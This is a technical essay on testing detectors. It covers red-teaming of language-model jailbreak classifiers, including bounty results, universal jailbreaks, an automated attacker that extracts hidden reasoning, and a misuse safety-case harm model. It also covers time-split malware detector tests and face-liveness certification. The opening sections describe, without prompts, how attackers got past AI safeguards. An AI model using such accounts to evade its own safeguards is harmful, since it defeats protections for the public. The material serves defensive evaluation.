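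A cleaner comparison would assign testers at random to the old and new systems in the same weeks, with the same questions and rewards.

### Who was looking

According to the main text of the 2026 paper, no single attack in the bounty programme answered all the questions. But according to a footnote, expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Both statements are true, but a buyer who read only about the bounty would have wrongly concluded that no one had found a universal jailbreak.

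People had also jailbroken the first version. In February 2025, soon after the campaign in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic opened a demonstration system to the public for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats, and a total of $55,000 paid to four teams, each of which had found a universal jailbreak, a nearly universal one or several separate ones.

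Government testers had better access than bounty participants. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute classifier scores, internal documents and versions of Claude with some or all of the protection removed. The testers found universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards instead of patching the single fault. Cunningham and colleagues thank both bodies for testing various versions but don't report what the testers found against the final one.

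Bounties and expert teams complement each other because a bounty attracts many people with different ideas, while an expert team can work on one difficult attack for months. A bounty's results also depend on its rules. Sharma and colleagues note that testers were paid as soon as an answer reached half the detail of one from an unguarded model, so they had little reason to make an attack stronger. The highest-scoring reports in the first campaign mostly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, a later round began with people from the earlier one. They knew the system well, but returning testers may also keep trying the same ideas.

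### What counts as a vulnerability

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with separate classifiers to guard against cyberattacks. Within days, researchers at Amazon got past them, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats this as a plain failure of the restriction. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it a minor case, because weaker models could find the same software flaws and Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block some probably harmless work. A retrained classifier now blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also raises more false alarms on routine coding.

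The following month Anthropic published a draft scale that rates the severity of such jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to obtain. Because the scale compares the jailbreak with tools available at the time, the same model behaviour can score high one year and zero a few years later. The count of severe jailbreaks could therefore fall because other tools have improved, without any change in the classifier.

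Definitions also changed the result of a later test with outside cybersecurity experts, who reported breaking 11 of 22 combinations of task and model. Anthropic rejected 9 of these because the experts had used a less protected model to write or run part of the attack. This rule is sensible for measuring what the better-protected model contributes, but a real attacker can use both models.

### Automated attackers in 2026

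That test was part of Anthropic's work on Anvil, an automated attacker built on Claude, which the company presented in November 2026. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results. Human testers in a bounty for the biology classifiers had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three more. Anvil attacked the same questions behind three generations of classifiers. It found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers had in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and it matched them in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours to find jailbreaks that yielded significantly harmful information.

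In another test, the classifiers had to stop Claude from revealing its hidden reasoning. Human experts sent about 102,200 requests before their first serious success, and Anvil sent 435. This 235-fold difference is rough because each figure comes from a single success. But it is far larger than the twofold differences between classifiers in the table above, so those could easily come from differences between testers.

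The same work compared results on a fixed list of attacks, against an adaptive attacker and on live traffic. As Anthropic updated the classifiers, the miss rate on the fixed list fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, almost an 80-fold improvement. Anvil, the adaptive attacker, needed only about three times as many requests as before the updates to succeed in half of its sessions. On live traffic, successful extraction of the reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for one model and from 33.8% to zero for another, though Anthropic had improved other safeguards in the same period. A buyer who saw only the fixed-list results would have expected a much larger improvement against Anvil and on the first model's live traffic than actually occurred.

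People still found attack strategies that Anvil missed. Claude sorted samples of the biology attacks into 54 strategies, of which 30 were used by both people and Anvil, 18 only by people and 6 only by Anvil. If the two searches were independent, a capture-recapture estimate would multiply the 48 strategies people used by Anvil's 36 and divide by the 30 they shared. That gives a total of about 58, so around four strategies would remain that neither had tried. This estimate is probably too low, because researchers can give Anvil strategies to start from, which increases the overlap.

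Outsiders can't easily copy Anvil by using Claude. When Anthropic left the attacking model's own safeguards on, those safeguards blocked 97% of the sessions. They offer no protection against someone who runs the attack with a different model.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how red-team results could help a developer judge whether a model is safe enough to release, which a discovery rate alone can't establish. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The paper's example concerns novices who try to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

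The developer first draws up a set of harmful requests and records how many each tester gets answered after each hour of work. Testers keep their accounts during the test, but the developer adds the time that a ban would have cost them. This gives E(r), the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Experts then estimate four other quantities: the number of attempts per year, a; the expected damage from a success, D; the distribution of time that people are willing to spend, f(t); and the chance of success after time t, p(t). The expected harm per year is

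R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R with no assistant and again with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the harm that the assistant adds. The safeguards enter by delaying progress. If a novice can use Q answers a day, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

so a person reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) days later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 60 answers from an AI assistant. An unguarded assistant gives two a day, so the project takes 30 days. Ten people a year attempt it, 40% of them would persist that long, and one in ten of those who persist succeeds. That gives 0.4 successes a year. If safeguards add 90 days and only 5% of people would persist for 120, the figure falls to 0.05. If 0.02 successes a year are expected without any assistant, the unguarded assistant adds 0.38 and the guarded one adds 0.03. A new universal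 jailbreak that removes the 90-day delay would raise the guarded assistant's addition to 0.38, regardless of how many hours the red team had spent testing it.

The table lists which of the safety case's assumptions a new attack could break. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harm model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values for all of them.

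| Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|
| Serious harm takes at least two weeks of effort | A jailbreak that gets the assistant to do most of the work in days |
| The number of attempts is fixed and spread evenly, even after a jailbreak appears | A published jailbreak that attracts many people at once |
| Attempts are independent | One shared jailbreak that helps everyone |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | A jailbreak that also makes a success more damaging |
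| People make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | Attackers who plan around whatever the jailbreak unlocks |
| Extra requests per day don't help | Software that can use thousands of answers a day |
| After a jailbreak, progress depends only on the assistant and how far a person has got | People who have prepared everything except the blocked answers |
| Only one route to harm matters | An attack that opens another |
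| The test requests represent what attackers need | An attack that works mainly on other requests |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | An attack on a fault that only the live system has |
| Testers are more capable than novices | Novices who buy a jailbreak or run an automated attacker |
| The model behaves the same in tests and in use | Tampering with the training data |
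| Bans cost attackers time | A cheap way to open new accounts |
| The developer corrects a failure within a month | An attack that stays secret or resists retraining |
| The safeguards stay in place | An attacker who can switch them off |

A safer assumption is that a jailbroken assistant is no more useful than an unguarded one, because jailbreaks often make a model worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

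Anvil's results cast the most doubt on the assumption about testers. Clymer and colleagues want testers to have proven skill, bonuses for success and no shares in the developer, and would let testers buy jailbreaks on black markets. They define a novice as someone with less than $30,000, so Anthropic's $35,000 reward is more than any single novice could pay for a universal jailbreak. But the comparison fails if the seller has many customers, or if a program can find the jailbreak for the cost of running it.

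Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month limit arbitrarily. They argue it is short enough because, in an example simulation, harm takes three months to pass the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak appears. Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 report from Amazon's researchers took less than three weeks, including a complete suspension. But criminals who find a jailbreak have strong reasons to keep it secret, and the month begins only when the developer notices the jailbreak.

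Safeguards can also fail without an attack. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Red-teaming the classifiers would not have revealed this, so a safety case also needs continuous checks that they are running on every route to the model.

In May 2025, Anthropic based its case for stronger safeguards partly on red-team results from earlier classifier versions and warned that the safeguards' effectiveness might change. Clymer and colleagues likewise describe a safety case as continuing work rather than a one-time certificate, and call their harm model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. The model suits harmful projects that need many answers over weeks or months, because delay then discourages people and gives the developer time to react. It would be of little use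 for a prompt injection that forwards someone's private mail, where the attacker needs to succeed only once and the harm is immediate.

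## Malware detectors tested on samples newer than the detector

Red-team campaigns need skilled attackers and large rewards. Malware researchers can get unseen attacks more cheaply because criminals release new malware every day. In a time-split test, researchers freeze the detector on some date and test it only on files that appeared later. This is a held-out test, like leaving one dataset out, but the files are split by date, so the tester has less freedom to choose a flattering split.

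### How a random split leaks the future

Suppose a malware family first appears in November, and a year's collection contains five of its files. A tester trains a detector on a random 80% of the collection and tests it on the rest. If one of the five files ends up in the test set, the chance that training includes at least one of the other four is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The detector then only has to recognise a close relative. A detector frozen at the end of October, like one protecting a customer attacked in the first week of November, would have trained on none of the family's files.

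Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured this effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They set three rules for a fair test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- The malware and the harmless files in each test period must come from that same period.
- The share of malware in the test must be realistic, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

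Two published malware detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 when samples were split randomly between training and testing. The scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32 when Pendlebury and colleagues trained the detectors on samples from 2014 and tested them on samples from the next two years.

The second rule prevents a detector from telling the classes apart by age. If all the malware is older than the harmless apps, a detector can separate them by which Android functions existed when each app was written. The problem persists in newer Windows collections. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) found that the year in a file's compilation timestamp separated their malware from their harmless files with an AUROC of 0.83. They removed timestamps from the detector's input.

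Breaking the third rule can hide the decline. With 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid's F1 was 0.97 on a random split and 0.96 on a time split. A program that flagged every app would have scored 0.95.

To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate a score f for each of N test periods, usually months, and take the area under the resulting curve:

AUT(f, N) = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ (f_k + f_(k+1)) / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1.

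AUT stands for "area under time". Over 24 months, it was 0.58 for Drebin and 0.64 for a neural network, but Drebin did better in the first few months, so a buyer who expects frequent updates might prefer it. Buyers can't see that early lead from the AUT alone, because a detector that gets worse over time can have the same AUT as one that stays steady. For example, monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.70, the same as a steady 0.70. Anyone setting an expiry date therefore needs the monthly figures.

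### Frozen antivirus products

Antivirus laboratories ran time-split tests long before TESSERACT. In 2009 the magazine Virus Bulletin added one to its product reviews (Hawes, 2009). It used malware from each of the three weeks before vendors had to submit their products, and from the week after. The earlier weeks tested how quickly vendors added detection of new malware, and the last week tested how well the products detected malware without such updates. Hawes expected detection rates to drop sharply in the last week, and trials broadly confirmed this, though there were many surprises among individual products.

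The laboratory AV-Comparatives ran a larger test of this kind. For AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), testers froze 12 products on 3 March 2015, cut them off from their vendors' servers, and gave them 1,463 malware samples that appeared shortly afterwards. If a product's scanner missed a sample, the testers ran it to see whether the product would stop it by its behaviour. Five of the results were:

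| Product | Blocked | Left to the user | Protection rate | False alarms in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 1,448 | 0 | 99% | 9 |
| ESET | 1,253 | 0 | 86% | 1 |
| Emsisoft | 777 | 667 | 76% | 16 |
| Avast | 985 | 0 | 67% | 77 |
| ThreatTrack | 682 | 0 | 47% | 50 |

The two products with the lowest protection rates in the table also had the most false alarms, so raising more false alarms doesn't explain the higher protection rates. Emsisoft scored 76% because the laboratory gave half credit whenever a product asked the user what to do. It would have scored 53% if users always chose wrong and 99% if they always chose right.

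By then many products were consulting their vendors' servers about each suspicious file. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) first adopted its *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* in 2009. The 2016 version points out that testers can't freeze such a product because they don't control the servers. AMTSO advises giving all products the same sample at nearly the same time, since vendors whose products are tested later have had longer to learn about it. Testers can also run many cases over a long period and compare the averages. They may be able to record the product's version only at the start and end of the test, which makes it hard for certifiers to state exactly what passed.

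AV-Comparatives called this objection to frozen tests a marketing excuse. It argued that vendors' servers mostly recognise malware somebody has already reported, and that many companies turn off the connection to those servers. But it later stopped the frozen tests. According to its *Archive of AV-C Tests/Reviews 2004-2024*, the discontinued tests had become less interesting or other tests partly covered them. Its Real-World Protection Test lets products download updates before every test case, according to *Which settings and conditions are used for your tests?*

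A live test measures the protection a customer gets on a given day, including the work of the vendor's staff, so a weak detector could do well if the staff respond very quickly. A frozen test measures what the detector can do before the staff have reacted, which is the only protection the first victims of a new attack have.

Laboratories also need fresh samples for every test. *Vendors’ reaction to undetected malware samples* reports that after AV-Comparatives sent vendors the files their products had missed, many of the products detected every file in the test set within 100 days. Those perfect scores are not evidence that the products had become better at detecting new malware.

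### EMBER2024 and its challenge set

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent public dataset for such tests. It covers 3.2 million Windows, Android, Linux and PDF files collected over 64 weeks, each dated by its first submission to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Detectors train on files from the first 52 weeks and are tested on files from the last 12. A detector that combines many decision trees caught 94.48% of the later malware at a 1% false-positive rate.

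This figure has two weaknesses as a forecast. First, Joyce and colleagues read it from the curve of results on the test files, so it doesn't show how well a threshold set before testing would have worked. Basciano and colleagues did set a threshold before testing, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%, and got 1.45% on their test files. Second, Joyce and colleagues removed near-copies only within each week, so a test file may closely resemble a training file from an earlier week. Such copies can be very common. When Basciano and colleagues kept only one file from each group with identical code, a collection of 57,293 malware files shrank to 11,562.

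EMBER2024 also has a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged when the files were scanned again at least 30 days later. Joyce and colleagues also picked out 75 malware families that appeared in the test period but not in training. The table compares the three kinds of malware, each mixed with the same 303,000 harmless files. The precision-recall area is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the detector catches more of the malware.

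| Malware | Malicious files | AUROC | Precision-recall area | Same area with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| Families absent from training | 2,709 | not given | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 0.954 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

Part of the drop from 0.997 to 0.57 occurs because malware is rarer in the challenge test, which lowers precision. But malware was rarer still in the test on new families, where the detector did much better, so the challenge files must be harder to detect. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on how rare malware is, confirms this. The share of wrongly ranked pairs rose about 15-fold, from 0.3% to 4.6%.

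With 75 new families, a tester could bound the share of families on which the detector does worse than on any in the test, since 59 are enough if drawn at random. But Joyce and colleagues give only a pooled figure, which would hide a family that the detector missed entirely.

The challenge set mostly tests evasion rather than ageing. Joyce and colleagues drew it from all 64 weeks, and Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, count only 605 of its 4,868 Windows files as newer than the training data. The set also leaves out the best-hidden malware, because EMBER2024 would label a malicious file harmless if no product flagged it on the second scan. A detector that caught such a file would be marked as having made a false positive.

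Sample dates are uncertain. A first-submission date shows only that a file existed by then, and Raff and Kapoor know of samples that existed for months or years without reaching a service like VirusTotal. So a vendor may have had a "new" file before freezing its detector. Compilation timestamps are also unreliable, because malware authors forge them and they are often wrong in harmless software too. Raff and Kapoor trained models to estimate the first-submission date from a file's contents, but the errors were comparable to a substantial part of the collection period.

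### How fast detectors decay

Published rates of decay differ widely. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 of a detector built on an earlier version of EMBER fell from 0.948 to 0.905 between mid-2023 and late 2024. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, found much faster decay in ten Android detectors, even though they updated each one every month with labels for 400 more apps. Each detector's F1 fell by 0.008 to 0.016 a month over the 30 months to December 2024.

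Herzog and colleagues ran some of the same methods on three older datasets and found a mild decline on one and none on the other two. The rate of decay therefore depends on both the detector and the malware the tester collected.

A time-split test of a detector built on a general-purpose language model is fair only if it uses files that appeared after the model's training data ends. *Moirae* (2026) reports that a detector made of several language-model agents kept an accuracy of about 87% to 92% on Android apps from 2017 to 2021, while a conventional detector trained on apps up to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. But the language model's training data probably included information about malware from those years, so the agents' steady accuracy may not carry over to newer malware.

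### Detectors that abstain or call for retraining

Some detectors are designed to detect when they are out of date. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) proposes quarantining doubtful files until an analyst can examine them. When the detector classifies a file as harmless, for example, the software calculates what share of known harmless files fit that class no better than the new file does. If the share is very small, the file is unusual for that class, and the software withholds the verdict. This is the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, applied to each class separately.

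*FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) describes software that sorts known malware into clusters and records the distance from each cluster's centre to its outermost member. The software flags any new file that falls outside the nearest cluster. Once enough flagged files form a cluster, it treats them as a new family. It can learn to recognise that family from a few labelled examples before a full retraining.

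On malware families left out of training, FARM reached an average F1 of 0.85 after learning from a few labelled examples and 0.94 after full retraining. Both scores depend on analysts having already labelled samples of the new family, so they don't measure how reliably FARM first flags one. That reliability can vary widely between families. In *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025), the best method for detecting files from unknown families had an F1 between 0.62 and 0.98, depending on which of eight Android families was new.

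If the drift warning misses a new family that resembles known malware, it may do little harm, because the detector will probably block the family anyway. New malware that resembles harmless software is more dangerous, since it can get past both the detector and the drift warning. A wave of unusual but legitimate software can also set off the warning and trigger needless retraining.

Herzog and colleagues tested how well 16 combinations of detector and confidence score identified the detector's mistakes. The 400 most uncertain apps made up about 12% of those arriving in an average month. At best, they included 31% of the month's errors, and the rest were among apps the detector seemed surer about.

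Withholding verdicts on uncertain apps lowered F1 on the remaining apps for 9 of the 16 combinations, because it removed correct malware detections faster than it removed errors. With the CADE detector, one confidence score raised F1 by 4.2 points, while another lowered it by 35.5 points and sent analysts about twice as many apps as planned. The four combinations based on *Transcending Transcend* did best, gaining 6 to 7 points. A vendor who relies on withholding verdicts should therefore report separate results for it, including the number of files that analysts must review.

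### Setting an expiry date

A certifier can use a time-split test to decide how long a certificate should last. The laboratory keeps a frozen copy of the detector and its threshold, tests it every month on newly collected malware, and withdraws the certificate once it can no longer show that the detection rate meets the requirement. The extended *TESSERACT* study (2024) supports evaluating detectors over a set period, such as the next three months, and finds that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently.

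A certificate that tolerates a loss of five points of F1 would last three to six months at the rates Herzog and colleagues measured on their main dataset, but it would never expire on the two datasets without a decline. The certifier therefore has to choose the source of the malware before testing, and that malware should resemble what the customers face.

A laboratory can't measure today how much a detector's performance will decline over the next year. It can test last year's version on this year's malware and assume that the current version will decline in the same way, but that assumption is weaker if the vendor has since replaced the model. For a product that changes daily, the certificate would have to cover the vendor's updating process and be based on repeated live tests. Testing a frozen version would still show how long protection lasts when a customer's updates stop.

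A time-split test also rarely includes malware aimed at the product under test. Malware authors have the most reason to practise evading widely used products, so an obscure detector may do well because nobody has tried to evade it. Even the challenge files in EMBER2024 had evaded other companies' products, not the detector that Joyce and colleagues trained. *REPLICANT* (2026) finds that a detector's ability to cope with change over time is largely separate from its ability to resist malware designed to evade it, so a certifier vouching for both also needs an adaptive test.

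## Face liveness detection: certification by accredited laboratories

A bank that opens accounts online may ask a new customer for a selfie and a photo of their passport. One program checks the document and another compares the two faces. A third, the liveness detector, tests whether the selfie shows a real person in front of the camera at that moment. Passive liveness detectors examine an ordinary picture or video, while active ones also require the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head.

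Face liveness detection has the most developed certification regime of any type of AI detection, with accredited laboratories, fixed sample sizes and written pass marks. But standards bodies designed most of it for presentation attacks, in which a fraudster holds a photo, mask or screen in front of the camera. They are still writing the international rules for video injection attacks, in which the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds false footage into the system.

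### A separate result for each type of attack

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, defines two error rates. The "bona fide presentation classification error rate" is the detector's false-positive rate, the share of genuine users it classifies as attackers. The "attack presentation classification error rate" is its miss rate, the share of attacks it classifies as genuine.

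Testers have to report the miss rate separately for each type of attack instrument, so a laboratory can't hide a weakness to paper masks in an average over all attacks. A type, which is the same thing as an attack family, covers all instruments made by the same method from different people's faces.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark, so a vendor can truthfully advertise that its product was tested under the standard, whatever the result. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of a newer standard, notes that the 30107 series lists nine points where someone could attack a biometric system but covers only the first, the sensor.

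### How a product earns a FIDO certificate

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its passwordless login standards, sets the missing pass marks. Version 4.1 of its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers two certification programmes, one for biometric components of devices, such as the face or fingerprint check that unlocks a phone, and one for identity checks that compare a selfie with the photo on a document.

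The vendor sets the threshold before the test, and nobody may change it until the test is over. The laboratory uses the same setting to measure how often the product rejects genuine users, accepts the wrong person and accepts an attack. A vendor therefore can't pass the attack test with a strict setting and the user test with a lenient one.

The laboratory then chooses 14 types of instrument, which the FIDO Alliance must approve. Six come from Level A, which covers attacks that a layperson could prepare within a day using ordinary equipment. For faces, these include photos printed or shown on a screen, and cheap deepfakes made from a single photo and shown on a screen. Eight come from Level B, which covers attacks that require up to a week, more skill or better source material. These include paper masks and videos of the victim. The laboratory must tailor four of the Level B types to the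 technology in the product. It does not test Level C, which includes silicone masks, 3D-printed faces and the most sophisticated deepfakes.

Fifteen people enrol in the system, and the laboratory makes one instrument of each type for each person, or 210 in all. It checks that the instruments are good enough for a fair test, for example by trying them on a similar system without liveness detection. A tester presents each instrument ten times, which makes 150 attempts per type and 2,100 in total. An attempt counts against the product only if the whole system accepts it, so an attack that passes the liveness detector but fails the face comparison does not count.

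| Programme | Most accepted attacks for any one type | Most accepted attacks overall |
|---|---|---|
| Device component, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% (22 of 150) | no limit |
| Device component, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% (10 of 150) | no limit |
| Identity check, both levels | 7% (10 of 150) | 4% (84 of 2,100) |

Under the overall limit, at most eight of the 14 attack types can reach ten accepted attacks. Without that limit, an identity check could accept ten of every type, or 140 in all. These limits are also much stricter than those in the FIDO Alliance's early drafts. A January 2018 draft allowed an attack type to succeed in almost half of attempts, provided that most types stayed below 20%.

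A 7% acceptance rate would still be high if an attacker can retry. The FIDO Alliance requires identity checks to stop after five tries, although it recommends that laboratories turn this limit off during testing. If each try independently had a 7% chance of success, an attacker with five tries would have a 30% chance of getting in.

### What 150 attempts can show

When the FIDO Alliance tests how often a product rejects genuine users, it allows for sampling error by requiring the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to stay below the limit. For attacks, it compares only the observed rate with the limit. A product can therefore accept 10 of 150 attack attempts and meet a 7% limit. If the 80% rule also applied to attacks, it would be able to accept only 7.

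The table gives the highest acceptance rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence. The figures in the third column apply if all 150 attempts are independent. Those in the last column apply if each instrument either always works or never does, which leaves only 15 independent trials.

| Attacks accepted | Share of attempts | Upper bound, 150 trials | Upper bound, 15 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
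| 0 of 150 | 0% | 2% | 18% |
| 10 of 150 | 6.7% | 11% | 28% |

The first row is the rule of three applied to one instrument type. The truth probably lies between the two columns, because the tester's angle and the light vary a little between presentations while the mask stays the same. Ten acceptances could come from ten different masks that each worked once or from a single mask that worked every time. The second case is a greater risk to the person whose face is on that mask, but the certificate doesn't show which case occurred. For the lowest device levels, 22 acceptances out of 150 give an upper bound of about 20% on the acceptance rate, even if every attempt is independent.

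These bounds apply to further instruments of the same type. For a new type, the relevant sample size is 14, the number of types tested. If types were exchangeable, the next one would have a 1 in 15 chance, or about 7%, of doing better against the detector than any in the test. A laboratory could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 19% of types would do better than the best one tested.

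Even that is generous, because the FIDO Alliance deliberately leaves out Level C, so the tested types are not a random sample. It also counts each make or model of printer, phone or monitor as a separate type, even though two printers may produce nearly identical photos. The Alliance's staff must approve the selection and keep laboratories roughly equivalent, which limits how far a laboratory could fill its list with near-duplicates.

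The public record of a certificate is short. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* gives one attack figure for each of two certified identity checks:

| Product | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| iProov Dynamic Liveness 9.0.3 | 0.00% | 0.14% |
| Candour-Biometrics 1.4.0 | 1.76% | 4.40% |

Candour's 1.76% matches 37 accepted attacks in 2,100 attempts. Because no attack type may be accepted more than ten times, at least four types must have succeeded, but the 37 could be spread over all 14. The laboratory reports the results for each type to the vendor and the FIDO Alliance, and only the vendor may show that report to anyone else, so a buyer should ask the vendor for it. Both certificates run until January 2028 and name the software version, and the buyer also has to check that the vendor is offering that version.

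Such a certificate supports a claim about particular attack instruments at a particular setting. A vendor who used it to claim that no photo or video can fool the product would risk a complaint like the one the US Federal Trade Commission brought against IntelliVision.

### Rating how hard an attack is

FIDO's levels are a simplified version of the attack-potential ratings from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. These ratings describe an attacker by the time, skill, equipment and knowledge the attack requires. ISO/IEC's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems*, now under revision, applies the Common Criteria to presentation attacks.

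Such a rating is the kind of threat model Carlini and colleagues asked for, expressed in numbers. If the laboratory and the vendor agree beforehand how strong an attacker the product must resist, the vendor can't dismiss a successful attack as unrealistic. The product fails if the attack falls within that limit; otherwise the attack counts as a remaining risk.

Under the draft injection standard, the evaluator scores each successful attack twice, once for the effort of discovering it and once for the effort of repeating it against a real target. The total determines the level: 10 to 19 points is "basic", 20 to 29 "enhanced basic", 30 to 39 "moderate" and 40 or more "high".

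The table scores an invented attack using points from the draft. An expert needs more than 25 days, confidential documents and purpose-built equipment to discover the attack. Repeating it takes an expert up to three days with specialised equipment. The last column shows how the points change if somebody turns the attack into a program that a layperson can run on an ordinary computer in an afternoon.

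| Factor | Discovering the attack | Repeating it | Repeating it with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Skill | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Access to the product | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the victim's face | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Human supervision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **16** | **7** |

At first the attack scores 27 + 16 = 43, which is "high", so a product that only has to resist attacks up to "moderate" would pass even if the attack fools it. Once the program exists, the score drops to 27 + 7 = 34 and the same product would fail, even though the detector is unchanged. Both the draft and the FIDO Alliance accept that ratings change over time, and the Alliance expects to revise its levels as knowledge of attacks spreads. A certificate that is valid for years may therefore come to rely on an outdated rating.

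The points are a convention. Nobody has measured whether an expert is worth five points and a month of work ten, and two laboratories may disagree about whether an attacker is "proficient" or "expert". A score of 39 can fail where a score of 40 passes, so a report should include the points for each factor as well as the level.

### Instruments the vendor has not seen

In the FIDO test, the laboratory has to give the vendor the recipes, procedures and materials for the chosen instruments well in advance, so the test is not held out. This disclosure is fair to vendors and makes results comparable, but a vendor can build the same instruments and train the detector on them before the test. The four tailored types come closest to an adaptive test, since the laboratory designs them around the product, but the vendor also gets the recipes for those.

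Researchers test detectors against new attacks by leaving whole types of attack instrument out of training. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) surveys public datasets, including OULU-NPU (2017), which tests detectors with different cameras, lighting and attack devices, and SiW (2018), which has test protocols for attack media that were not in the detector's training data. Howard, Plesh and colleagues warn that such datasets are of limited use for judging commercial products, because developers can add public images to their training data.

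A tester can avoid this by keeping the attacks secret. NIST (2023) tested passive detectors that vendors submitted as software. According to the liveness vendor ID R&D, NIST told participants about some attacks and withheld others so that nobody could tune for them. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that the test covered 82 algorithms and nine attack types. NIST gave the miss rate at a 1% false-positive rate and the false-positive rate at a 1% miss rate, so vendors couldn't improve their results by choosing a convenient threshold. But the algorithms worked on stored pictures and videos, so the results don't cover a product's camera software or its instructions to users.

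The FIDO Alliance could combine the two approaches by keeping the recipes for the four tailored types secret. If a detector fails badly on one in five unfamiliar types, four secret types drawn at random would include at least one that it fails on 59% of the time, and eight would include one 83% of the time. Even a few secret types would therefore be a useful check, although a pass would not prove much.

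### The Homeland Security tests

The US Department of Homeland Security has run its own tests of liveness detectors at a facility in Maryland. It published two sets of results in 2026, one from tests with genuine users only and one from tests that also included attacks.

Howard and colleagues, who include a Homeland Security researcher, tested nine passive detectors from nine companies on selfies by 634 paid volunteers. The companies had configured them to reject 1% of genuine users. The volunteers used three phones. In one condition, staff guided them under office lighting; in another, the light was dim; and in a third, an app took the picture automatically without help from staff. To meet the benchmark, a detector had to reject fewer than 3% of users on its worst phone.

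Seven of the nine detectors met the requirement in office light, four met it with automatic capture, and one met it in dim light. The table shows five of the detectors, with the false-positive rate on the worst phone.

| Detector | Office light | Automatic capture | Dim light |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |

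Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all nine detectors. For a typical detector, it predicts a false-positive rate of 1.4% in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in dim light. Individual detectors differed considerably. Detector C rejected almost nobody in good light, so a buyer who tested it only in an office would have had no warning of problems in other conditions.

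A certificate may not reveal that a liveness detector's threshold was set on unrepresentative genuine attempts, which is the same problem as setting a prompt filter's threshold on the wrong harmless prompts. The FIDO Alliance requires some variation in each person's ten genuine attempts, such as changes of lighting, pose or expression, but laboratories don't necessarily test environments that only cause more false rejections. If customers complain about rejections at night, an operator may relax the threshold, and the laboratory's results on attacks then no longer apply.

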